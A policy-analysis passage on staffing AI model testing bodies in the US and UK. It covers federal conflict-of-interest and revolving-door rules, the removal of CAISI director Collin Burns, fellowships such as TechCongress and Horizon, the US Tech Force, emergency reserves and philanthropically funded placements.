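A researcher can pass security vetting and still have to stay away from the most useful part of the job because of ties to an AI company. The people who know a company's models best have often worked on them. They may own shares in the company and may hope to return to it or join a rival. Paul Christiano, for example, led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended before he became CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

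In the United States, an official who mishandles such ties can commit a crime. Britain mostly deals with them through civil service employment rules.

### What American officials may not do

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a government matter that will affect their own finances. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), the ban also covers the finances of certain people and organisations tied to the official, including a spouse, an outside employer and a company with which the official is negotiating a job. Testing a model before release would normally fall under the ban, because a bad result could delay the product and lower the value of the developer's shares. Even a tester who owns no shares would have to drop an evaluation of a Google model once they started job talks with the company.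 The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful breach.

Small holdings are exempt, but only if the shares trade publicly. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. An official with $10,000 of Alphabet shares could therefore test a Google model, while one with $1,000 of shares in a private AI company could not test that company's models.

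For IPA assignees, conflict-of-interest rules cover the finances of the university or nonprofit that lent them as well as their own. A researcher on loan from a testing nonprofit, for example, could not work on an evaluation that might affect the nonprofit's contract with the developer.

Section 209 bars outsiders from paying or topping up a federal employee's salary for government work, so an AI company can't make up the difference between its own pay and a federal salary. A former employee may stay in the company's ordinary pension or share plan, but a company that let shares go on vesting as a favour to someone entering government would risk breaking the law. If a company learns that an employee is joining the government and then gives them a leaving payment of more than $10,000 outside its normal schemes, the employee must stay out of matters involving the company for two years. The Congressional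 Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* notes that the legal term for this is an "extraordinary payment".

Section 207 applies after people leave government. Testers can join a company whose models they tested, even the next day. But they may never represent it to the government on a specific matter they worked on, such as its testing agreement. For two years they also can't represent it on specific matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year in government. They may still advise the company internally.

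Senior employees must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Outside the top executive posts, this rule covers employees whose basic salary is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, or $197,220 in 2026. It would not cover a researcher earning the ordinary federal maximum of $197,200. If the House bill to let the US testing centre pay up to $292,300 passes, the centre's best-paid researchers would come under the rule.

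A separate ethics regulation covers an official's former employer, even if the official has sold all their shares in it. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the work sooner if it decides the government's need for the official outweighs this concern.

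### One engineer and five companies

Suppose an engineer leaves a private AI company for a full-time post on a team that tests models from five companies, including the former employer. The engineer has vested shares that cost $100,000 and are now worth $600,000, plus $400,000 in unvested shares. Selling the vested shares would bring a $500,000 gain and, at an assumed 20% tax rate, a $100,000 tax bill.

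| Remedy | Cost to the engineer | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | None on the vested shares | No work on one company's models for as long as the engineer owns the shares |
| Ordinary sale | $100,000 in tax and any later rise in the share price | No work on that company's models until the sale, and normally for the first year |
| Sale with tax deferral | Any later rise in the share price, with the tax due later | The same, plus the wait for a certificate |
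| Waiver | None on the vested shares | Possible doubts about the results, and still a separate decision on the first year |
| SGE status, staying at the company | None if the company agrees to the absences | At most 130 days a year, and no work on the employer's models |

In the first four cases, the engineer has resigned and would normally lose the $400,000 in unvested shares. The company's share plan causes this loss, which would be the same if the engineer had left for a university or a rival, so changing the federal conflict rules would not recover the shares for a full-time recruit. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic whistleblower, gave up his equity to leave the company.

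The ethics office does have a choice about the vested shares. The engineer first lists them on a disclosure form. Federal law does not generally require a sale, although some regulators require it, according to the Congressional Research Service. But an agency can order a sale if the conflict is substantial, as *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an older federal ethics guide, explains.

Recusal is the least burdensome option for the engineer, but it can exclude them from a large share of the team's work, much of which consists of comparing models. On a team that tests five companies, the engineer would miss 40% of the head-to-head comparisons, because four of the ten possible pairs include the old employer. On a team that tests only three, they would miss two-thirds. An ethics official could also extend the recusal to some tests of rival companies, because a damaging report on a rival might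 raise the value of the engineer's shares.

Even one recusal can disrupt a small team. If the team has two cyber specialists and one can't work on a company's models, nobody is left to check the other's results. The recused engineer can usually still help with general tools, such as a sealed test environment, but should ask an ethics official first. Because the market has so few companies, the official may decide that even a general standard affects a small, identifiable group.

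Selling the shares removes the financial conflict, but the engineer may have to stay recused for months until the company permits the sale. A stock market listing would make selling easier, though companies often bar staff from selling for several months afterward. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in late October that Anthropic had filed the registration document for a public offering.

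Congress softened the cost of forced sales by letting federal employees defer the tax. For the engineer, it would work like this:

1. Start the federal job, disclose the shares and ask for a certificate of divestiture.
2. Wait for the Office of Government Ethics to issue the certificate before selling anything.
3. Sell the shares.
4. Within 60 days, put the proceeds into permitted investments, such as US Treasury bonds or a diversified fund.

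The engineer has to reinvest all $600,000 to defer the whole tax bill, and then owes the tax when they sell the new investments.

A conscientious recruit can easily lose this benefit by selling too early. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Pentagon nominee sells her shares right after her confirmation hearing, before she takes office, and then can't get a certificate. The engineer could lose the chance to defer $100,000 by selling before starting the job to avoid a conflict.

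The deferral covers only capital gains. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Commerce Department employee who must sell shares bought through options can't get a certificate of divestiture because the gain counts as ordinary income. Before accepting the job, an engineer with options or restricted stock should therefore ask a tax adviser which part of the gain would qualify.

A waiver would let the engineer keep the shares and still test the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers*), the agency must find that the holding is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. That would be hard to argue for $600,000, about three years' salary at the federal cap, but easier for a few thousand dollars in shares that the company won't let the engineer sell. Agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal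 nor a sale is reasonable. They must also make waiver letters available to the public, according to the legal information site PolicyRisk, so a journalist could obtain the letter just as the team published a favourable result.

### What SGE status changes

A Special Government Employee (SGE) is someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, or about half the working days in a year. The ban on outside pay does not apply to SGEs, so an AI company could keep paying the engineer's salary, and the unvested shares could keep vesting. Mahmood wants to use the status for a reserve of technologists who serve the government without leaving their companies, and LawAI proposes a similar reserve for AI emergencies.

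SGE status solves the pay problem but not the conflict of interest. Section 208 still applies, and the engineer is an employee of one of the companies being tested as well as a shareholder. SGEs also can't defer tax on a forced sale, because the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* (2010) excludes them. An easier kind of waiver, based on whether the need for an SGE's services outweighs the conflict, is available only to SGEs on advisory committees.

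The arrangement could work well when the expert's subject does not affect the employer's interests, such as when an engineer spends two months helping an agency secure its own computers. It suits model testing less well, because the other companies under test compete with the engineer's employer and may refuse to show an unreleased model to someone who will soon return to a rival.

For a full-time tester with a large holding, a sale with tax deferral is usually the best option. The manager can assign the engineer to the other four companies for the first year and then add the old employer. But knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date quickly, since a year covers several generations of models. If the engineer is one of very few people who understand a particular safeguard, the agency has good reason to authorise the work earlier, with a second tester checking it. Either way, the engineer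 remains bound by confidentiality agreements with the old employer.

### British rules on shares and later jobs

Britain has no direct equivalent of section 208. AISI's staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could further through their official position. They must then follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing the shares. They also need permission for outside work that might conflict with the job. A breach can lead to dismissal, but it is a crime only if the conduct amounts to an offence such as bribery or misconduct in public office.

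AISI can disregard a trivial holding without a formal waiver, but two managers could reach different decisions on the same shares. A written policy on shares in AI companies would let recruits find out whether they would have to sell before they resign from their current jobs.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can apply to the jobs civil servants take for up to two years after they leave government. Senior civil servants must apply for approval before accepting an outside job. More junior staff need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Many AISI testers would meet the second condition. For example, a tester who had spent a month examining an unreleased OpenAI model would need to apply before joining Anthropic.

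The department can approve the move, impose a waiting period, restrict the person's work for the new employer or forbid them from lobbying the government. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the most senior cases. The government then abolished it and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that also approves AISI's hiring exceptions. Departments still handle applications from most other staff, so AISI's parent department would decide an ordinary research engineer's application.

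These rules go further than American law in one respect, because a British department can delay the new job itself, while section 207 only limits contact with the government afterwards. But they are harder to enforce, because a department has little power over someone who has already left, and a long unpaid wait would be hard on a researcher whose 24-month contract has just ended. AISI should explain the rules in the offer letter so that recruits who expect to return to industry know how long they might have to wait.

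### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 CAISI lost a new director, Collin Burns, and most accounts suggest the reason was his ties to an AI company. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarises the Post as reporting that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

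The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a different version. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal corrected the article, which had originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI. When Fall resigned in July, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, again described Burns as the administration's initial pick.

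The two versions may be partly compatible, because onboarding often continues after a new employee's first day and Burns could have spent four days in the job without finishing it. The versions differ more seriously over who made the decision and why. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but gave no specific objection to Burns.

Most later accounts are closer to the Post's. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration had removed Burns over his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. In a letter, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China asked the commerce secretary to reply by 1 September with a justification for the removal (Khanna, 2026).

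Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the government. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, so if the White House learned of this only after he started his government job, someone had failed to make a simple check.

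One possible objection to Burns is a financial conflict of interest, which would arise if he stood to gain from CAISI's decisions, for example through Anthropic shares. If he held shares, he could have resolved the conflict by selling them. MeriTalk, Mitchell and Transformer mention neither shares nor a ruling by ethics officials, so their accounts offer no evidence that a financial conflict was the reason.

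Loyalty is harder to judge than financial interest. A former employee with no shares might still go easy on old colleagues, or be unusually hard on them after a bad departure. For a junior tester, a year's recusal and a second reviewer would largely address this. But a director who stayed out of all Anthropic matters would miss a large part of the centre's work, and a deputy would have to approve the results. The government could reasonably have decided that this arrangement was too awkward, but it should have considered the problem before appointing the director.

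The remaining objection is political. The administration distrusted Anthropic and may not have wanted one of its former researchers in charge. No sale or recusal could have fixed that, but political distrust can fade quickly. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" in early September. A candidate with the same career might have been acceptable five months later.

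Elected governments are entitled to choose senior officials they trust, but a candidate from an AI company may have to give up a job and a large amount of unvested stock before taking office. The department should get the White House's written agreement before it asks a candidate to resign, and the candidate should ask to see that agreement. Christiano was still at CAISI months afterwards, so the case does not show that former AI company staff were generally unwelcome.

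### Do the rules keep out experts or prevent capture?

Mahmood argues that AI experts hesitate to enter government because they would have to give up private income and sell most of their technology shares. LawAI argues more narrowly that, in an emergency, someone who serves for only a few weeks has little reason to sell shares, and that restrictions on later work can last much longer than the job. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Mahmood nor LawAI counts the candidates who refused a post for these reasons.

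The engineer's example suggests that divestment rules are only part of the problem for full-time recruits. The largest certain loss is the $400,000 in unvested shares, which the engineer gives up by resigning. The engineer can defer some or all of the tax on the vested shares, so the main cost of a forced sale is missed growth. That could be very large if the company does well, although selling also protects the engineer if the share price collapses. Looser divestment rules would most help people with large vested holdings and do little for a researcher who has just joined a company.

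Critics on the other side fear capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. This can happen without bribery, since officials may share the industry's assumptions or avoid upsetting a company they would like to work for. Critics make similar charges against foundations. For example, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) concerns White House staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by an Anthropic investor.

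Research on other agencies gives some support to both sides. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which, like the US testing centre, is part of the Department of Commerce. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The extra patents also seemed to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

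Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, is more encouraging. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 of its lawyers across 284 civil cases. Lawyers who went on to private firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps because a tough record showed their skill. However, there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

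A model tester's incentives resemble those of both the lawyers and the patent examiners. Finding a serious flaw in a famous model advertises a tester's skills, much as winning a hard case advertises a lawyer's. But testers also make judgements that few outsiders see, such as why a model failed a task. A tester who wanted a job at the model's developer could resolve doubtful cases in its favour, as some patent examiners seem to have done.

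The direct evidence from AI is thin but mildly reassuring. AISI employs people who came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable all list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. So AISI staff evidently report problems in the products of companies where some of them used to work. However, the documents don't show who ran the tests or what they missed, and the companies chose what to publish.

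Both studies concern jobs people take after government, which is where American law is weakest for ordinary testers. Section 208 has firm rules on shares and on job talks that have begun, but it doesn't cover a tester who only hopes for an offer next year. A ban on joining any AI company after government would close that gap, but it would also deter many of the people a testing team needs. A few researchers might accept a one-year ban if the government paid them during it. Those payments would cost up to $197,200 per person, or about 2% of the US centre's $10 million allocation.

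A monitoring team can limit the influence of staff ties to AI companies by adding checks to the testing itself. It can set the scoring rules before it sees the results, have someone from a different background review doubtful cases, and rotate which company's models each tester evaluates. It can also publish how many of its staff came from each company and how many evaluations needed a recusal, without naming anyone. A tester who begins job talks with a company has to stop work on its models immediately, so the manager should make sure at least two people can run each company's tests.

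## Fellowships, fixed tours and reserves

Some researchers who would never join the civil service permanently will agree to serve for a year or two. Governments recruit them for tours of duty, fixed periods after which both sides expect the person to leave. AISI's 24-month appointments work much like tours, but AISI finds the recruits itself. In the United States, nonprofits and a central government programme find and test many candidates, then refer them to the offices that need them.

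### From application to exit

TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes the steps for its 2027 fellowship:

1. Applicants send two essays, a technology policy memo and a résumé without their name on it. The deadline was 25 June 2026.
2. Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Reviewers read the applications without knowing who wrote them, hold interviews of 20 and 45 minutes, and check references.
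3. In January the fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works, including how to write a memo and how committees run investigations.
4. They then have about three weeks to meet interested offices and choose one.
5. They work in that office as regular staff do, until October or December.
6. Halfway through, TechCongress starts helping them look for their next job.

More than six months pass between the application deadline and the first day, so a fellowship is no faster than most federal hiring. But applicants get an answer within about ten weeks, and the host office gets a technologist without having to find, test or pay one.

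### TechCongress and Horizon

Travis Moore founded TechCongress and described it to Congress in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). The Open Technology Institute's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2015) advertised for a first class of three. TechCongress (2026) reports that it has placed more than 130 fellows, 16 of them in 2026, with equal numbers going to Democratic and Republican offices. Fellows must be US citizens or eligible for DACA, a programme for people who came to the country illegally as children. They do not need a security clearance, although committees that handle secrets may be reluctant to take those without one.

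The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon's founders were Remco Zwetsloot, previously at CSET, and Joan Gass, and critics have objected to its funding sources. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete short paid work tests. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a recruitment post, the fellowship includes ten weeks of part-time remote training, and green card holders can apply, though they could not get a security clearance.

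The table compares these fellowships with two government programmes. The stipend figures come from TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, and from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The pay figures for the government programmes come from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

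| Programme | Who it recruits | Length | Pay per year | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early career | Technologists with 2 to 6 years' experience | 10 months | $78,000 | 16 in 2026, both tracks together |
| TechCongress, senior | Technologists with at least 8 years' experience | 12 months | $96,750 | See above |
| Horizon | Specialists, with or without policy experience | Usually 1 to 2 years | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by seniority | More than 80 since 2022 |
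| US Tech Force | Mostly early-career engineers | Up to 2 years | $150,000 to $200,000 | About 500 at work in November 2026 |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologists | 2 years | $86,000 to start in Washington | 70 in 2024 |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service adds $17,000 a year in place of benefits, so a senior fellow receives at least $207,000, almost $10,000 more than the ordinary federal salary cap. Federal employees also get a pension and subsidised health insurance, which narrow or reverse the difference. Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* gives a length of six to twelve months, but Horizon promises one to two years of funding in another notice, so an applicant should get the length in writing before giving up a job.

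### How many fellows monitor AI

Most of these fellows do general policy work. TechCongress tells applicants that they will advise on technology policy, not deliver products, so its fellows do not test models. Some still need to understand test results. A fellow preparing a hearing on the US testing centre, for example, has to explain its findings to a senator. At least two of the five 2025 fellows who moved into full-time congressional jobs cover AI. Connor Sandagata advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and Ilona Bodnar handles AI and quantum technology for the Senate's homeland security committee.

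Horizon places fellows closer to the testing bodies. Its past hosts include the Department of Commerce, which contains the US testing centre, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advert, describes the placements as primarily in AI and biotechnology policy. Horizon's placement total combines people who might assess models with people who write about biotechnology at think tanks, so it doesn't show how many monitor AI. These fellowships are more likely to give a testing centre someone who can explain its results than someone who can run its tests.

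The host organisation fully directs and supervises a Horizon fellow's work, according to Opportunity Desk, a listings site.

### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is much larger than either fellowship. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring technologists into agencies across the government, and aimed to recruit 1,000 in the first class. The administration had just pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of federal jobs.

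For the US Tech Force, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) recruits and tests applicants, then offers a shared list to agencies, which hire under Schedule A and pay the salaries. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* compares this design with the Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme in which OPM also chose finalists and left agencies to hire them. Over the ten years before that programme ended in 2025, on average half of the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring gave finalists time to take other jobs.

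The Tech Force has had similar trouble getting people on the list into jobs. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, had hoped to have 1,000 recruits as early as the end of March 2026. By May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June, and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If agencies keep up their June-to-November pace, the first class will be full in about May 2027.

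Officials gave several reasons for the delay. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel offices were unused to hiring from a central list and had wrongly assumed that laid-off federal employees had priority for the jobs. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, cited lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily on administrative leave as a result. Kupor maintains that the hiring programme is going well, and its growth since June partly supports this.

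Tech Force recruits enter at GS-14, a grade that normally requires years of experience, though some have only just left university. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the usual skills for the grade and that their pay could hurt morale on the teams they joined. That could easily happen at the US testing centre. Its February advert for testers of advanced models required specialised experience and offered pay from $121,785, below the Tech Force minimum of $150,000.

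Agencies must pay these salaries from their existing budgets. Mahmood suggests that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's pay. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, a third of the lowest salary in the range but a quarter of the highest.

### What the recruits work on

The programme's listed work is putting AI to use in agencies, building applications, modernising data and delivering digital services. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the list should also include evaluating AI models, partly because engineers can rarely get such experience outside government and the work might attract stronger applicants.

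The newer branches of the programme have other priorities too. War Force, the Pentagon's version, seeks hundreds of engineers skilled in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes them as young recruits on two-year terms who will help the military adopt AI. At OPM itself, Kupor planned to have fellows look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Few of the 500 people at work in November are likely to be testing advanced models.

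The US testing centre could ask for some Tech Force recruits. Commerce participates in the programme, and OPM's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* tells agencies reserving posts for technologists to use the Tech Force where it applies. But the department would have to pay for the recruits. Five at the lowest salary would cost $750,000 a year, or 7.5% of the centre's $10 million allocation, and experienced colleagues would need to train them.

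### Partner companies and their shares

OPM announced 29 partner companies at the launch and later added nine. The partners include the AI developers Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Google's public-sector business, but not Anthropic. They offer training, help alumni find private-sector jobs, and nominate employees to serve in government, mostly as managers of the younger recruits. OPM wanted more than 100 of these managers, but in May only three or four were going through onboarding.

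The managers either resign or take unpaid leave. Leave is attractive because the company can let their restricted stock units keep vesting (turning into shares in stages). OPM worried that continued vesting would violate section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that it generally would not.

In the lawyers' example, with dollar amounts added here for illustration, a large, listed company awards an engineer $240,000 in stock units in December 2024. The units vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. In January 2026 the engineer takes a year's unpaid leave to join the Tech Force. Four instalments, worth $80,000 at the original share price, vest during that year. The lawyers treated these as a reward for earlier work, because the company had fixed the amounts and dates before anybody discussed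 government service.

Under this arrangement, the engineer must stay out of any matter that affects the company. The company should offer the same leave terms for comparable purposes. It should also make any discretionary share awards before nominating someone, because a new award during the tour could break the law. The lawyers did not consider shares in start-ups, whose policies are less settled, so an engineer at a young AI company cannot rely on their opinion without further advice.

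Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes several ethics lawyers critical of the plan. Richard Painter, who advised President George W. Bush's White House, said that an official who held AI shares while advising on AI "would have been a no-go". Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to a company. Kupor defended the policy in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), writing that nearly everyone he wanted from the private sector had deferred pay of this kind and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable.

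Kupor's argument is reasonable for an engineer who rebuilds a benefits website, provided the employer is not bidding for the contract, but much weaker for someone who tests AI models. The Justice Department's lawyers assumed that Tech Force staff would work on separate technology projects and would not make policy, whereas a tester's report can affect when a company releases a product. An engineer on leave also remains the company's employee, so section 208 would bar them from testing its models for the whole tour, not just the first year. A testing centre should probably not take staff on leave from companies whose models it tests.

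### Reserves for an emergency

A reserve would require less commitment than a tour because members would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. LawAI's proposed National AI Reserve Corps would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits and get them security clearances in advance. The government might call them up, for example, after the theft of a powerful model's files or during a cyberattack that used AI. Members would have job protection similar to a military reservist's.

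LawAI proposes appointing the members as Special Government Employees. If an emergency unexpectedly ran past the 130-day limit, they would keep that status for the rest of the 365-day period. They would receive roughly General Schedule pay or a capped stipend, which their regular employers could supplement as far as the law allows. Former officials warned LawAI that civilians from different organisations can easily get confused about who is in charge. The corps would therefore practise together, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many members already attend.

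Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve would use the same legal status for part-time technical work in normal times. Under the proposal, Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million for pay and clearances, or the defence secretary could start a smaller pilot under existing law. It would mainly help the military use AI, so it would do less for model testing than LawAI's reserve would.

A small emergency corps could be fairly inexpensive. At current prices, Top Secret investigations for 200 people would cost about $1.2 million. Ten days of exercises a year for each member, paid at a daily rate based on the ordinary federal pay cap, would add about $1.5 million annually. Travel and an office to run the programme would be extra.

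Availability is a bigger problem than cost. LawAI acknowledges that many experts would have little reason to join and that companies may refuse to release staff in an emergency, when they need those people themselves. If one company's model caused the emergency, the engineers who knew it best would probably work there, and conflict-of-interest rules would normally stop them from working on it for the government. They could still help as the company's representatives. The reserve would therefore need many members from universities and independent nonprofits who could check what the company told officials.

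LawAI considers four possible hosts for the corps. The White House has prestige, but a new president could easily drop the programme. The Department of Energy employs many scientists, though emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. NIST has the testing centre, which has expertise in the field but is already overstretched. The centre could perhaps help choose the members while a larger department handled their clearances and pay.

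The government could also keep contractors on retainer, clear them in advance and pay them only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts before disasters happen so that it can get help quickly. Using contractors would avoid some of the hiring rules, but the monitoring agency would still need its own experts to check their work.

### What a tour can accomplish

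Fixed tours bring in current knowledge. A researcher who has just left an AI company or a doctoral programme knows recent methods that a permanent official may never have used. The tour ends by the time that knowledge is out of date, and someone else can take the post.

Fellowships work best for projects with a clear end. Fellows in the US Digital Corps, a government programme for early-career technologists, launched a public dashboard on organ transplants. According to the Corps' *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort*, the dashboard reduced the number of organs allocated out of sequence. A testing team could ask a fellow to build a set of cyber tasks or a scoring tool that colleagues can keep using.

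Getting started takes up much of a short tour. TechCongress's early-career fellows spend at least six weeks of their ten months on orientation and finding an office. In 2026, matching with offices ran through February and March, so a fellow who settled on an office at the end of March had seven months left. Top Secret clearances for Pentagon contractors have recently taken eight months on average. A two-year recruit who waits that long has sixteen months left for classified work and will spend some of them looking for another job.

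An option to extend a tour would help. The Presidential Innovation Fellows is a federal programme to which GSA appointed 17 people in 2026. Fellows serve for 12 months, but a fellow and an agency can agree to continue for up to two years, according to the programme's *Common questions*. For recruits who want a permanent job, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president let Tech Force alumni take ordinary federal posts without competing against the public, ideally with up to three years after their tour to do so. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have a similar right.

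People on tours also tend to have little authority. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a bill passed. Tech Force teams report directly to agency heads, which should help them get decisions, but the Institute for Law & AI worries that this could cut them off from permanent staff. If a testing team has enough permanent staff, it can avoid that by pairing each temporary recruit with one of them.

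Tours can also end early for political reasons. The US Digital Service brought technologists into government for fixed terms until President Trump made it the home of DOGE, his cost-cutting team, in January 2025. Many of its staff quit or lost their jobs over the next few months, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that around 50 remained. As of May 2026, the Digital Corps had not taken on a new class under the second Trump administration.

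### Reading the retention figures

The fellowships report strong career outcomes. In one call for applicants, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or graduate programmes. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

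Horizon and TechCongress define success differently, so Horizon's rate, which is three times as high, is not directly comparable. Horizon counts graduate school and policy jobs outside government. By that measure, at least two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would count as successes, and nearly all would if policy jobs in industry counted too. Longterm Wiki gives Horizon a lower rate of over 90% and a higher total of more than 150 placements, possibly because it includes people from Horizon's other programmes.

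Both records also reflect whom the programmes choose. TechCongress judges applicants partly on their potential to lead in technology policy and on how the fellowship fits their career plans. Horizon looks for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology. Many of these people might have found policy jobs anyway, so a high rate does not show how much the fellowships changed their careers.

Perfect placement rates are also weak evidence of demand. Every TechCongress fellow has found an office, but the offices get the fellows free. When agencies had to pay a salary and a fee for Presidential Management Fellows, half of the finalists went unplaced. Of the roughly 130 TechCongress fellows, 35 (about 27%) later got full-time jobs in Congress, which is stronger evidence because those offices had to spend their own money.

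A fair evaluation would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place. If 90% of the fellows and 60% of the near-misses worked in policy three years later, the programme's estimated effect would be about 30 percentage points, not 90. Choosing by lottery among finalists with equal scores would make the comparison more reliable. Evaluators would need to combine several years of results, because in a class of 16 one person changes the result by six points. They should also count fellows who left early, and report government jobs separately from jobs at think tanks and companies.

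For AI monitoring, the evaluation should also cover the host teams. It could compare teams that received a fellow with similar teams that requested one but did not get one, and record how many tests each completed, how much time permanent staff spent on training, and whether the team could still run the fellow's tests a year after the fellow left. OPM could begin such a study now, because the earliest Tech Force recruits do not finish their two years until spring 2028. OPM assesses applicants centrally, so it can identify people who scored about as well as the recruits but never got an offer.

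## The dispute over philanthropically funded placements

Donors pay the fellows from Horizon and TechCongress, so the fellows cost their host offices nothing. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon's money came from a foundation with strong views on AI and close ties to two AI companies. Since then, critics have accused the foundation of buying influence, while defenders reply that government badly needed the help. Such placements are generally lawful, so the dispute is mostly about what the donors get in return.

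### How donors can lawfully pay

Outsiders normally may not pay federal officials for government work, and the House of Representatives has its own ban on private support. Funded placements rely on exceptions to these bans.

| Route | How the money moves | Main condition | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fellowship | The sponsor pays the fellow | The programme mainly educates the fellow | The sponsor confirms its role in writing |
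| Senate fellowship | The sponsor pays the fellow | The same, as judged by the supervising senator | Regular reports on who pays and how much |
| IPA assignment | A foundation funds a nonprofit, which lends an employee to an agency | The nonprofit is eligible and has employed the person for 90 days | A written agreement between lender and agency |
| Unpaid expert post | A nonprofit pays the expert, who waives federal pay | The work differs from that of regular staff | Usually a confidential financial disclosure |

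The House counts free labour as private support, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts a fellowship if it mainly educates the fellow and gives special interests no undue advantage. Members can choose their fellows but can't raise money for the programme, and they must not assign work that benefits the sponsor directly or indirectly. In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company keeps paying a scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company.

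This rule is much harder to apply to a foundation. A foundation that wants Congress to take AI risks seriously has an interest in almost every AI bill. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, it could bar the foundation's fellows from all AI work, or only from work that would bring the foundation money. The manual doesn't specify which reading is correct, or whether the rule also covers a donor who funds the sponsor.

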